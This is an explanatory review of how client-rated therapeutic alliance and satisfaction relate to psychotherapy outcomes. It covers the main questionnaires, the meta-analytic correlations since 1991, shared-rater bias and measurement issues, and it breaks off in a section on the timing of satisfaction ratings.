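# Client satisfaction and therapeutic alliance ratings as predictors of psychotherapy outcome

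## What clients rate and what counts as getting better

Psychotherapy treats psychological problems through conversation, usually between one client and one trained therapist who meet about once a week for some months. Finding out whether it worked takes at least as long as the treatment, so clinics and researchers also ask clients early on how good a session was or how well they and their therapist work together. These ratings are proxies, which people measure in place of the outcome that matters because they are available sooner or cost less.

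The outcome is the client's score on a measure of symptoms or functioning after treatment, or the change in that score since intake. A satisfaction rating is the client's score for how good or useful a session or a whole treatment was. An alliance rating is a questionnaire score for the collaboration between client and therapist, and it can come from the client, the therapist or an outside observer. These concepts are distinct, but the questionnaires that measure them overlap somewhat, and a link between two scores means little if both include the same question.

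### The working alliance

Most researchers still use Bordin's (1979) account of the alliance, from *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*. The idea came from psychoanalysis, where Elizabeth Zetzel coined the term "therapeutic alliance" in 1956 for the patient's ability to join forces with the analyst. Bordin's version fits any therapy and has three parts.

The therapeutic alliance has three parts. The first is agreement on goals. A client who is sure that all his trouble comes from his boss has not agreed to a treatment that aims to change his own reactions. The second is agreement on tasks, meaning what client and therapist will each do, such as the client saying whatever comes to mind on a couch or keeping a daily tally of the times he spoke up. The third is the bond, the trust and attachment between them. How much of it a therapy needs depends on the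 work. Giving someone a form for recording assertive acts takes a different bond from sharing one's own feelings with them.

Liking the therapist is at most part of the bond. Bordin expected it to matter more in therapy that meets three times a week for years than in therapy that ends within three months. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* used the records of 221 clients at a training clinic and found some evidence that disagreement over goals or tasks, the other two parts of the alliance, was more likely than a weakening bond to end in a rupture (a breakdown in the collaboration). Some of that difference may come from the definition, since researchers commonly count such disagreement as a kind of rupture in itself.

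Alliance differs from satisfaction in that it may grow stronger even while the client is complaining about the treatment. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) prints an exchange from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety in which this probably happens. The client begins by calling the therapist the expert and waiting for instructions. If the therapist had accepted this, the client might well have gone home content. Instead, the therapist replies that the two of them need a common understanding of how to proceed, and the client then calls the thought diary he has agreed to keep "damned silly stuff". The joke hides worries about what an honest diary might bring up, and the therapist starts to work through them with him.

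Bordin also proposed that change would depend more on the strength of the alliance than on the method of therapy. He had little direct evidence, all of it from psychoanalytic treatments, and testing the idea more widely required a way to measure the alliance.

### The questionnaires

The most common instrument is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI). Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg based it on Bordin's three parts, with twelve statements for each. The California Psychotherapy Alliance Scales (CALPAS) add the client's commitment and capacity for the work. *The Revised Helping Alliance Questionnaire (HAq-II)*, by Luborsky, Barber and colleagues (1996), presents the current form of a third instrument. The Session Rating Scale, which Miller and Duncan (2000) issued as the *Visit (Session) Rating Scale*, is short enough to fill in after every session.

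Satisfaction has its own questionnaires, including William Stiles's Session Evaluation Questionnaire, which covers a single session, and the eight-item Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8), which covers a whole service. Skar-Fröding, Clausen and colleagues (2021) print all eight CSQ questions in *Relationship between satisfaction with mental health services, personal recovery*, a study of 292 people with psychosis in Norway.

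| Questionnaire | What the client rates | Scoring | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI | Alliance | 36 items, 1 (never) to 7 (always); total 36 to 252 | "We agree on what is important for me to work on" |
| CALPAS | Alliance | 24 items, 1 to 7; average 1 to 7 | "Did you feel that you were working together with your therapist…?" |
| HAq-II | Alliance | 19 items, 1 to 6; average 1 to 6 | "At times I distrust the therapist's judgment" (reverse-scored) |
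| Session Rating Scale | Alliance in one session | 4 items, 0 to 10; total 0 to 40 | "I felt heard, understood, and respected" |
| Session Evaluation Questionnaire | Satisfaction with one session | Pairs of opposite adjectives, 1 to 7; averages for depth and smoothness | "This session was: shallow … deep" |
| CSQ-8 | Satisfaction with a service | 8 items, 1 to 4; total 8 to 32 | "Did you get the kind of service that you wanted?" |

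A Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. A total of 48 is middling on the twelve-item WAI in *Working alliance inventory applied to virtual and augmented reality (WAI-VAR)*, which has a maximum of 84. The same total is high on the revised short form in *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome*, which also has twelve items but a maximum of 5 points each, or 60 in total.

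To describe how far two scores go together, researchers use the correlation coefficient, $r$. Take each client's score on both questionnaires, convert it to standard deviations above or below the average ($z$), multiply the two numbers, and average the products over all $n$ clients:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

The correlation, $r$, is 1 if the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Flückiger and colleagues estimated the correlation between alliance and outcome at .28. Squaring $r$ gives the shared variance, which is the fraction of the variance between clients on one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

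Alliance questionnaires agree only moderately with one another. Flückiger and colleagues found 39 different alliance measures in the studies they pooled, and they report that the leading ones share less than half their variance, meaning they correlate below about .71. Client scores on the HAq-II and the CALPAS correlated between .59 and .69 in the cocaine-dependence trial that Luborsky and colleagues used. *The Psychometric Properties of the Session Rating Scale* reports that the four-item scale correlates .48 with the HAq-II and .57 to .65 with the WAI. Two clinics that use different alliance questionnaires may therefore rank the same clients rather differently. Clients and therapists may also differ, as Bachelor (2011), in *Clients' and Therapists' Views of the Therapeutic Alliance*, cites an average correlation of .36 between their ratings over 32 studies.

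### What the questionnaires mix together

One of the eleven items in the original Helping Alliance Questionnaire was "I have been feeling better recently". Because this item measures improvement, the total score is bound to correlate somewhat with symptom change. Luborsky and colleagues removed six items of this sort when they made the HAq-II, but the original version stayed in use. The Austrian study protocol *Process and outcome of outpatient psychotherapies under clinically representative conditions in Austria* has clients complete the original version after every session, and its investigators plan to use it to measure both change and the alliance.

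In *The German version of the helping alliance questionnaire*, Eich, Kriston and colleagues (2018) compared relationship and outcome items answered by 255 people with persistent depression, most of them after the first session. On a scale from −3 to 3, the relationship items averaged 1.56 and the outcome items −0.06, so clients thought well of the therapist but did not yet feel better. Even so, the two underlying factors correlated at .83, meaning that clients who gave higher answers on one set tended to give higher answers on the other. The wording may explain part of this. "I believe that my therapist is helping me" counts as a relationship item and "I believe that the treatment is helping me" as an outcome item, and most clients would probably answer those two similarly.

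Alliance ratings also pick up satisfaction. The last item on the Session Rating Scale is about whether the visit was right for the client overall, which is a satisfaction rating. The CSQ-8, a satisfaction questionnaire, includes a question on whether the services helped the client deal with problems more effectively. The wording of the WAI overlaps less with satisfaction, but it's less clear that clients read it the way its designers did. Paap, Karel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 66 studies of the instrument in *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties* and judged none of them sufficient on content validity (whether the items cover what they should). The designers had piloted the WAI on 29 graduate students and had not asked therapy clients whether the statements were relevant or clear. Interview studies that Paap and colleagues cite suggest that clients filling in an alliance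 questionnaire report their general experience of the treatment, including their satisfaction with it. Bachelor found something similar in a statistical analysis, where helpfulness weighed more in the ratings of 176 clients than in those of therapists.

Bordin's three parts of the alliance (goals, tasks and bond) are also hard to separate in clients' ratings. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* reports that among 317 men in a treatment programme, the WAI's goal and task scores correlated at .86, and each correlated with the bond score at .70 or more. A client's total score is informative, but the separate scores may not be distinct enough to show that the bond is fine and only the goals need attention.

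Published reliability figures don't settle any of this. Reliability is the consistency of a score, and the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely the items on a questionnaire move together. Flückiger and colleagues give .81 to .87 for the four leading alliance measures, and Skar-Fröding and colleagues found .91 for the CSQ-8. The grading that Bouchard (2018) adopts in *Assessment of the Therapeutic Alliance Scales* counts .80 as good and .90 as excellent. But alpha also rises with length. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ among themselves, it is roughly

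$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

so 36 items that correlate at a feeble .15 still reach .86. A high alpha is compatible with a questionnaire that consistently measures general contentment.

Another kind of reliability is the correlation between the same clients' scores on two occasions. It is .54 to .70 for the Session Rating Scale, but it was only .34 for the HAq-II between sessions 5 and 24 of the cocaine trial, which were roughly 16 weeks apart. A low correlation may reflect real change in the alliance over that time rather than an unreliable scale, but either way, one early rating is a poor guide to later ones.

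### Measuring the outcome

Most outcome measures are questionnaires as well. The Beck Depression Inventory has 21 items on symptoms such as sadness, guilt and loss of sleep, each scored 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 63. The PHQ-9 has nine symptoms of depression, which the client scores from 0 to 3 by how often they occurred in the past two weeks, for a total of 0 to 27. The OQ-45 is broader, with 45 items on distress, relationships and functioning at work or school, each scored 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 180. A higher score is worse on all three.

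Because the client fills these in, the same person supplies both the rating and the outcome. Someone who tends to see things in a good light will rate the therapy high and their symptoms low, whatever happened in therapy. This is shared-rater bias, and the remedy is to use an outcome from another source. The cocaine trial had two, a structured interview for depression and twice-weekly urine tests. Some studies instead use an outcome that overlaps with the rating. One of Bachelor's eight outcome measures was a single nine-point score for how helpful the therapy had been overall, which is effectively a satisfaction rating when the client gives it.

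Even with a good questionnaire, there are several ways to measure improvement, and they can disagree. Suppose Ben's PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 10 and Carla's falls from 10 to 5. Carla has the better final state, but Ben has the larger raw change, 10 points against her 5. A third measure, change adjusted for intake severity, compares each client's final score with the score predicted from intake. If the average final score across the clinic is 2 plus 0.4 times the intake score, Ben's predicted score is 10, which he matched, and Carla's is 6, so she did one point better than predicted. The adjusted result is the same whether intake severity is used to predict the final score or the raw change.

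The adjustment matters because raw change tends to be larger for people who start therapy at their worst. They have more room to improve, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average with or without treatment. Final scores instead favour people who started with milder problems. If those people also find it easier to get on with a therapist, alliance ratings will correlate with final scores even where therapy did nothing. Luborsky and colleagues found no relation between early alliance ratings and severity at intake, so this does not always happen, but a study that reports only final scores cannot rule it out.

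### One client over six sessions

Suppose a client called Nora fills in the Session Rating Scale at the end of each session and, a week later, a version of the PHQ-9 that covers the past seven days. Her ratings average 33 and her symptom scores average 15.

| Session | Rating (0–40) | Compared with her average | PHQ-9 a week later | Compared with her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −3 | 14 | −1 |
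| 2 | 34 | +1 | 16 | +1 |
| 3 | 28 | −5 | 17 | +2 |
| 4 | 36 | +3 | 14 | −1 |
| 5 | 32 | −1 | 16 | +1 |
| 6 | 38 | +5 | 13 | −2 |

After four of the six sessions, her symptoms were lower if she had rated the session above her own average and higher if she had rated it below, as one would hope. The correlation between the two columns of differences, called the within-client association, is −.69. The negative sign is favorable because higher PHQ-9 scores mean worse symptoms. Six sessions from one client can't prove anything, so a real study pools such differences over many clients.

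Another client, Omar, gives every session 39 or 40 and finishes treatment with a PHQ-9 score of 4. He rates his sessions higher than Nora does and ends up better, and if that pattern holds across the clinic, there is a between-client association. But Omar, like many clients, scores near the top of the scale, and his ratings barely change, so his therapist can't use them to predict which of his weeks will be good.

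In symbols, client $i$'s rating of session $t$ splits into two pieces, the client's own average and the departure from it:

$$x_{it} = \bar{x}_i + (x_{it} - \bar{x}_i)$$

Between-client studies use the first piece, which reflects everything lasting about a person, including temperament, the severity of the problem and how generously they fill in forms. Any of these might produce a link with outcome by itself. Within-client studies use the second piece, which removes these lasting differences by comparing Nora only with herself. It still reflects things that change from week to week. She may have had a few good days at work, felt better, and rated the session kindly for that reason, in which case the improvement produced the rating.

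The two associations also have different practical uses. The first is enough for a clinic that wants to know which clients to worry about. A therapist who wonders whether a better session on Tuesday would leave Nora less depressed the week after needs something closer to the second. Flückiger and colleagues also point out that sessions are grouped by client and clients by therapist, so Nora's average of 33 may partly reflect her therapist, whose other clients might also give 33.

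## How strongly alliance ratings predict outcome

Most research on alliance ratings examines the between-client association. The typical study collects one rating from each client and correlates it with how the clients are doing at the end of treatment. There are now hundreds of these studies, and researchers have pooled their results in several meta-analyses. The main estimates of the correlation from 1991 to 2018 all lie between .21 and .28. For ratings from the first five sessions, which a clinic can still act on, the correlation is about .22.

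### The estimates since 1991

Horvath and Symonds published the first synthesis in 1991 and found an average correlation of .26 between alliance and outcome over about two dozen studies (24 according to their abstract, 26 according to later papers). The estimate fell to .22 over 79 studies in 2000 and .21 over 100 studies in 2002. In *Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy* (2011), Horvath, Del Re and colleagues reported .275 from 190 samples and more than 14,000 treatments. Flückiger and colleagues published the largest synthesis in 2018, with 295 samples and about 30,000 clients, and found a correlation of .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299).

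This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each synthesis reuses most of the studies from the one before. Of the 306 studies in the 2018 synthesis, 201 had already been in the 2011 one. Flückiger and colleagues found that the older studies averaged .26 and the newer ones .22, a barely statistically significant difference. They suggest that the newer average is lower because newer studies use shorter questionnaires or cover a wider range of treatments. Horvath and colleagues had already noticed a slight decline and suggested that it occurred because recent studies more often adjust for intake severity and early improvement.

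Later syntheses cover narrower ground. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, ran one identical analysis on 17 sets of client records from nine countries, with 5,350 clients in total. The average alliance rating over the first seven sessions correlated .27 with symptoms after treatment, or .22 after adjustment for symptoms at intake. (The sign is negative in the original, since high symptom scores are bad.)

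### How the 2018 synthesis pooled its studies

To be included, a study had to call its measure an alliance, report an outcome at the end of treatment, and have more than five adult clients. The studies that qualified reported 1,465 correlations, or about five per sample, because one study may use two alliance questionnaires and several outcome measures. Treating all 1,465 as separate evidence would count the same clients several times over. Flückiger and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which in its basic form is

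$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the $i$-th correlation from study $j$, transformed by $y = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ so that its sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of clients. The average over all studies is $\mu$. A single result can differ from $\mu$ because study $j$ as a whole runs high or low ($u_j$), because one questionnaire in that study differs from the others ($w_{ij}$), or by chance ($e_{ij}$). Converting $\mu$ back into a correlation gives the pooled estimate.

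Chance alone does a lot here. The average sample had 100 clients, and with samples of that size, observed correlations would mostly fall between .09 and .45 even if the true value were .278 everywhere. But the actual scatter was wider still. The usual statistic for it, $Q$, was 1,017.6, where chance alone would give about 294 (the number of samples minus one). The share of the scatter that reflects real differences between studies is roughly

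$$I^2 = \frac{Q - 294}{Q} = \frac{1017.6 - 294}{1017.6} \approx 71\%$$

$I^2$ is a proportion, so it doesn't directly show how much the true correlations differ between studies. If every study had 100 clients and the true correlations were normally distributed, an $I^2$ of 71% would mean that 95% of them fell between roughly 0 and .53. Only 2% of the observed correlations were negative, so the lower end is probably slightly higher. The range is still wide enough that a clinic can't assume its own correlation is .28.

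The pooled figure would also be too high if researchers who found no link had not published their results. Flückiger and colleagues checked this with a funnel plot, which sets each study's correlation against its standard error. If small studies with weak results were missing, one side of the plot would be sparse, and it wasn't. They also calculated that it would take more than 1,000 unpublished studies to bring the average down to zero. This calculation offers limited reassurance, because the open question is whether the average should be .22 instead of .28, and far fewer unpublished studies could account for that difference.

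Comparing published with unpublished work is a more direct check for publication bias. In the 2011 synthesis, the average correlation was .28 in 21 unpublished theses and .29 in 141 journal articles. Larger studies did tend to report smaller correlations, which is a common sign of publication bias, but the decline wasn't steady. Studies with 100 to 200 clients had lower correlations than both smaller and larger ones. Horvath and colleagues suspected an artifact but couldn't identify it.

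### What a correlation of .278 means

Pick two clients at random and predict that the one with the higher alliance rating will have the better outcome. If both scores are normally distributed, the prediction is right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

When $r = .278$, the client with the higher alliance rating has the better outcome in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For an early rating, with $r = .22$, the figure is 57%. A correlation of .50 would raise it to two in three.

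By the same arithmetic, if a clinic flags the half of its clients with the lowest ratings, 59 of every 100 flagged clients will finish in the worse half of outcomes and 41 in the better half.

Predictions for a single client are even less precise. If final PHQ-9 scores at a clinic have a standard deviation of 6 points, a client whose alliance rating is one standard deviation above average should finish about 1.7 points better than average. But the typical error of that prediction is 5.8 points, compared with 6 points when predicting the average for everyone.

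Papers often give the shared variance instead of the correlation, usually as 8% or 5%. Both figures come from the 2018 synthesis, but they cover different ratings. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review of the field, gives 8% for alliance ratings from any point in treatment, which is the square of .278 (7.7%) rounded up. The 2020 paper by Flückiger and colleagues gives 5% for early ratings, which matches the square of .22. The 5% figure is the better one for predicting outcomes while there is still time to change them.

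A third version of the result, $d = .58$, looks much larger but is equivalent to $r = .278$. Here $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

### Where the link is stronger or weaker

Flückiger and colleagues compared groups of studies to look for the sources of the variation. Most of the averages below are under .278 because the model for these comparisons also adjusts for studies with several outcome measures.

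| Comparison | Average correlation (number of samples) |
|---|---|
| Time of the alliance rating | Sessions 1 to 5: .22 (182); middle: .21 (51); within three sessions of the end: .30 (41); average of several: .29 (73) |
| Rater of the alliance | Client: .25 (223); therapist: .22 (40); observer: .22 (66) |
| Source of the outcome | Client: .25 (204); therapist: .29 (34); observer: .22 (66); other, such as dropout or rehospitalization: .23 (61) |
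| Client's problem | Depression: .26 (54); anxiety: .24 (23); eating disorder: .15 (11); substance use: .14 (29) |
| Outcome measure | Beck Depression Inventory: .28 (44); dropout: .18 (27); risk behavior: .17 (35) |
| Type of therapy | Cognitive behavioral: .20 (72); psychodynamic: .24 (57); interpersonal: .28 (9) |

The differences between types of therapy are small enough to be due to chance, which fits Bordin's view that the alliance matters in all of them. Results were also nearly the same in randomized trials (.24) and other designs (.25).

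The link seems to vary with the client's problem. It is clearly weaker in treatment for substance use, though this overlaps with the low figures for dropout and risk behavior, because almost all the studies that used those two outcomes were about substance use. It may also be weaker for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* puts it at about .16, but from only five studies.

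The original Helping Alliance Questionnaire, which includes items on feeling better, had an average correlation with outcome of .26 over 33 samples, compared with .16 over 8 samples for the revised HAq-II, which omits those items. The omitted items overlap with outcome and may have inflated the older figure, but eight samples are few, and the differences among alliance questionnaires as a whole were not statistically significant.

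### Could shared raters explain the link?

In many studies the client rates both the alliance and the outcome, so shared-rater bias could make the two ratings correlate even if the alliance were unrelated to the outcome.

Horvath and colleagues compared samples in which the same person rated both alliance and outcome with samples in which different people did. The average correlation was .29 in the first group (94 samples) and .25 in the second (96 samples). Taken at face value, shared raters add .04, about a seventh of the .29 correlation. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = .078$), but the studies in each group varied so much that a real difference would have been hard to detect. They also note that the difference has come closer to significance each time researchers have repeated the test with more studies.

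The correlation between observers' alliance ratings and outcome is the best evidence that the link doesn't arise only because the same person rates both. If it did, observers' ratings would barely predict how clients say they feel. In the 2011 synthesis, the average correlation with outcome was .29 for observers' ratings and .28 for clients' ratings. In the 2018 synthesis, the averages were .22 for observers and .25 for clients. Observers' ratings were the weakest predictor in the 1991 synthesis, so the ranking of raters isn't stable.

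These averages are not a perfect test, since in some of the studies an observer may have rated the outcome as well as the alliance. Some individual studies definitely used different raters for the two. Flückiger and colleagues list two small depression trials in which observers rated the alliance and clients filled in the Beck Depression Inventory. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found a correlation of $r = .23$ among 60 clients, and Sasso and colleagues found $r = .18$ among 57. In two larger trials on the list, clients rated the alliance and an independent rater assessed their depression. Constantino and colleagues found $r = .23$ among 220 clients, and Arnow and colleagues found $r = .45$ among 224. So alliance and outcome are still correlated when different people rate them. This doesn't show that the alliance causes the improvement, because an observer can also see that a client is already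 doing better.

Late ratings probably inflate the pooled figure more than shared raters do. In the 2018 synthesis, the correlation with outcome was .30 for ratings made near the end of treatment and .22 for early ones. The gap was wider in 2011, at .39 and .25. By the last three sessions, clients know fairly well whether therapy has helped them, so a rating made then is closer to an assessment of the results than a prediction of them.

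### Could the true link be stronger?

There are also reasons to think the figure is too low. One is that a single rating is a noisy measure of the alliance. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the rating and the outcome measure, the correlation without measurement error would be

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}}$$

If the alliance rating has a reliability of .60, which is within the test-retest range for the Session Rating Scale, and the outcome measure has a reliability of .90, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of .22 to .30.

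The other reason is that very few clients give low ratings. *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a trial for generalized anxiety disorder, reports a typical example. On the Working Alliance Inventory, scored from 1 to 7, clients at the end of psychoanalytic treatment averaged 5.92 with a standard deviation of 0.58. The middle of the scale is more than three standard deviations below that average, so presumably almost nobody rated the alliance as even mediocre. A correlation shrinks when one of the scores barely varies. If the ratings $k$ times as spread out followed the same straight line, the correlation would be

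$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(k^2 - 1)}}$$

With $k = 1.5$, a correlation of .22 becomes .32.

That formula assumes a linear relation between alliance and outcome, but some evidence contradicts this. *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes associated with two measures* (2023) found that the relation was far from linear in records from ordinary practice, where scores clustered near the top of the scale. Alliance ratings accounted for at most 2% of the variance in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about .14, and the last rating predicted outcome best. Because scores varied so little from session to session, the analysis classified changes only as better, same or worse.

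Which corrections matter depends on the question. A theorist who wants to know how strongly the alliance itself correlates with improvement has good reason to adjust upwards. A clinic with one early rating per client has to work with the noisy, bunched-up scores it gets, so it has no good reason to adjust upwards and should probably adjust slightly downwards for shared raters, to around .20. Averaging several ratings would remove some of the noise, but the average takes longer to obtain and includes later sessions, when the rating partly reflects progress.

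### Children and remote therapy

The evidence for young people is weaker than for adults, although the average correlation is similar. In *Prediction of Treatment Outcome From Relationship Variables in Child and Adolescent Therapy* (2003), Shirk and Karver pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of .20, weighted by sample size. But they had to include many measures of the relationship that were not alliance questionnaires, and studies that measured the relationship and outcome at the same time. Only one of the 23 studies met the standards of the adult syntheses, and its correlation was .08.

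Late measurement and using the same rater for both scores also inflated the correlation more in children than in adults. Alliance ratings from late in treatment correlated .27 with outcome, while early ratings correlated only .12. The average correlation was .29 in studies where one person rated both alliance and outcome, and .19 in the rest. Children's own ratings predicted outcome less well than their therapists' ratings (.18 against .29), and Shirk and Karver note that children tend to rate near the top of the scale. The correlation was higher for children with disruptive behavior (.30) than for those with anxiety or depression (.10), perhaps because a working relationship is harder to establish with disruptive children and so varies more.

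For therapy at a distance, early results looked just like those for therapy in person. The 2018 synthesis found .275 over 23 samples, mostly of internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy. Larger collections have since given lower figures:

- *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) covers therapy by video or telephone and reports .15 over 34 samples with 4,862 participants. The correlation was again higher for late ratings and for outcomes that the patients rated themselves.
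- *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) reports .21 over 40 samples with 2,864 participants.

The 2026 synthesis also separates the three parts of the Working Alliance Inventory. Agreement on tasks correlated .25 with outcome, agreement on goals .19, and the bond only .12. Clients in these programs seem to do better when the exercises make sense to them, and feeling close to the person behind the program seems to matter less. Clients' ratings of the three parts overlap heavily, so the exact differences are somewhat uncertain, but a question about how much clients like their helper would probably measure the bond, the least predictive part.

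### Alliance and dropout

A clinic may also want to predict which clients will drop out. Dropout has the advantage of being measured from attendance records rather than a questionnaire, so a client's general cheerfulness can't affect the alliance rating and the outcome in the same way.

*Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) pooled 11 studies with 1,301 clients and found $d = .55$, meaning that clients who dropped out scored on average about half a standard deviation lower on alliance than clients who stayed. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen dropout would have a weaker alliance than a randomly chosen client who stayed about 65% of the time. The link did not differ significantly by whether the client, the therapist or an observer rated the alliance. It was stronger in longer treatments and in inpatient settings, and weaker in samples where more clients had finished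 high school.

The syntheses that report correlations give .18 across 27 samples (2018) and .24 across 11 (2020). These are more consistent with the 2010 result of $d = .55$ than they appear. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome such as dropout depends on how many people are in each group. A $d$ of .55 corresponds to a correlation of .27 if half the clients drop out, but only about .21 if one in five does. The 2018 figure also comes largely from treatment for substance use, where clients leave for many reasons unrelated to how therapy is going.

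Dropout also affects the other correlations. Clients who leave early often have no final symptom score, and a study that analyzes only those who finished will lose many of its lowest alliance ratings. If most of the clients who left did badly, the study has excluded the cases in which a low rating would have correctly predicted a poor outcome.

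## How satisfaction ratings relate to symptom change

Results vary far more across studies of satisfaction than across studies of the alliance. Some studies find no correlation between satisfaction and symptom change, and others find one as high as .46, well above the pooled .28 for alliance ratings. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the satisfaction questions ask, who reports the change, and when. Even where the correlation is high, satisfaction isn't a safe way to compare services, because in several controlled studies people valued help that had no measurable benefit.

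### The conflicting results

Pekarik and Wolff (1996), in *Relationship of Satisfaction to Symptom Change, Follow-Up Adjustment, and Clinical Significance*, followed 152 adults at three urban community clinics. Clients rated their own problems and completed the Brief Symptom Inventory, a checklist of psychological symptoms, at intake, 10 weeks and 5 months. They also rated their satisfaction at 10 weeks and 5 months. Pekarik and Wolff scored outcome as change since intake, final state, and clinically significant change, meaning change that is too large to be measurement error and brings the client into the normal range. Satisfaction did not correlate significantly with any of these scores when they were based on clients' answers, but it had low but significant correlations with change and clinical significance when they were based on therapists' ratings. Shared-rater bias would produce the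 opposite pattern, with stronger correlations when clients rated both satisfaction and outcome.

A null result in a sample of 152 clients does not rule out a modest link between satisfaction and symptom change. At that sample size, an observed correlation of .15 is not statistically significant but is compatible with a true correlation of up to .30.

Studies of young people also found little relation between satisfaction and symptom change. *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement* (Lambert, Salzer and Bickman, 1998) examined 199 treated adolescents and distinguished satisfaction from both perceived improvement and measured change. Perceived improvement is a person's answer when asked whether the adolescent got better, while measured change is the change in symptom and functioning scores from before to after treatment. Because several informants answered,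 the analysis could separate the adolescent's condition from each informant's outlook. Satisfaction was unrelated to measured change. Parents' reports of perceived improvement also behaved more like satisfaction than like measured change, so a clinic that asks parents at the end of treatment whether things got better, without having used a questionnaire at intake, is largely collecting another satisfaction rating.

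*Relationship of Youth Satisfaction With Mental Health Services and Changes in Symptoms* (Aarons, Hawley and Hough, 2003) followed 369 young people, aged 9 to 18 at the start, and measured their satisfaction with services two years later. Satisfaction was minimally related to the symptom change that the young people reported and unrelated to the change that parents or interviewers reported.

Two studies at an outpatient clinic in Trondheim, Norway, found a much stronger relationship between satisfaction and symptom change. Patients there complete the PHQ-4, a four-question measure of depression and anxiety scored from 0 to 12, before and after treatment. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* (Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of .36 between satisfaction and improvement on the PHQ-4 among 338 patients. *Measuring patient satisfaction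 with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023) used a shorter version of the questionnaire with 467 later patients and found a correlation of .46. Satisfaction correlated even more strongly, at .53, with how well patients were functioning at work, at home and with other people when treatment ended.

The largest of these studies suggests that "satisfaction" covers several things that are related to outcome to different degrees. *Associations between symptom change and treatment satisfaction in specialized eating disorder treatment* (Ueland, Rø and Danielsen, 2026) used national register data on 774 Norwegian patients. At the end of treatment, patients answered one question on how they perceived the outcome, two on overall satisfaction and benefit, and six on their experience of the treatment, such as whether clinicians explained things clearly and involved them in decisions.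 Changes in eating disorder symptoms and daily functioning accounted for 27% of the variance in perceived outcome (a correlation of roughly .52), 15% in overall satisfaction (.39), and 7% in treatment experience (.26). So a study may find a strong or a weak link depending on whether its questionnaire asks about results or about how the staff behaved.

The two Trondheim studies may illustrate the same point. The CSQ-8 question on dealing with problems more effectively concerns results. The four-item version keeps this question, so it makes up a quarter of the total instead of an eighth. This could account for some of the rise from .36 to .46, although the two studies also had different patients.

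### Who reports the change

In Trondheim, patients rated both their satisfaction and their final symptoms right after treatment ended, so shared-rater bias may have raised the correlations. Aarons and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since they found a link only with the young people's own reports.

Hasler, Moergeli and colleagues (2004), in *Patient Satisfaction With Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment*, also found that satisfaction was related to change as patients saw it. They wrote to former patients in Zurich about a year after treatment, and 97 answered. Satisfaction tended to be higher among patients who named better coping with specific problems as one of their most important changes (r = .33) and lower among those who reported no change (r = −.41). An earlier study they cite found only a low correlation between satisfaction and improvement on a standard symptom checklist. Hasler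 and colleagues suggest that a small change on the checklist may matter a great deal to a patient, while a large one may not matter at all. That is plausible, but patients who liked the clinic may also remember more improvement than there was.

The link between satisfaction and improvement can't be fully explained by patients rating both. For underweight patients, Ueland and colleagues could also measure outcome by weight gain, recorded on hospital scales. Patients who gained more weight were more satisfied overall, and weight gain accounted for about 6% of the variance in overall satisfaction beyond what the questionnaires on symptoms and functioning explained. Weight gain was not significantly related to how patients had experienced the treatment. This is some of the best evidence that satisfaction reflects real improvement, and it is surprising because many people with anorexia fear gaining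 weight.

Research on multicultural competence, a therapist's ability to work with clients from different cultural backgrounds, shows that clients' ratings can correlate strongly with each other but much less strongly with outcome. Researchers often measure this competence by asking clients. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) pooled 18 studies and found that clients' ratings of it correlated .75 with measures of the therapy process, which included the alliance, satisfaction, the therapist's general competence and the impact of sessions. The correlation with symptom improvement was only .29. The ratings therefore shared 56% of their variance with the process measures and 8% with symptom improvement.

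Clients may form a general impression of the therapist and base their answers to every questionnaire about the therapist on it. Real competence could also improve the process of therapy much more than it improves symptoms, and client ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. The .75 is probably somewhat too high, since effects averaged .67 in published studies and .28 in unpublished dissertations. Even a high correlation between two approval ratings is poor evidence that either predicts recovery.

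### When clients give the rating

A rating given right after a first appointment can't reflect the result of treatment, since there isn't one yet. In *Predictors of patient satisfaction*, Jackson, Chamberlin and Kroenke (2001) showed what such ratings do reflect by surveying 500 adults who came to a general medical clinic with a physical symptom, most often pain. They asked the same question about overall satisfaction immediately after the visit, two weeks later and three months later.

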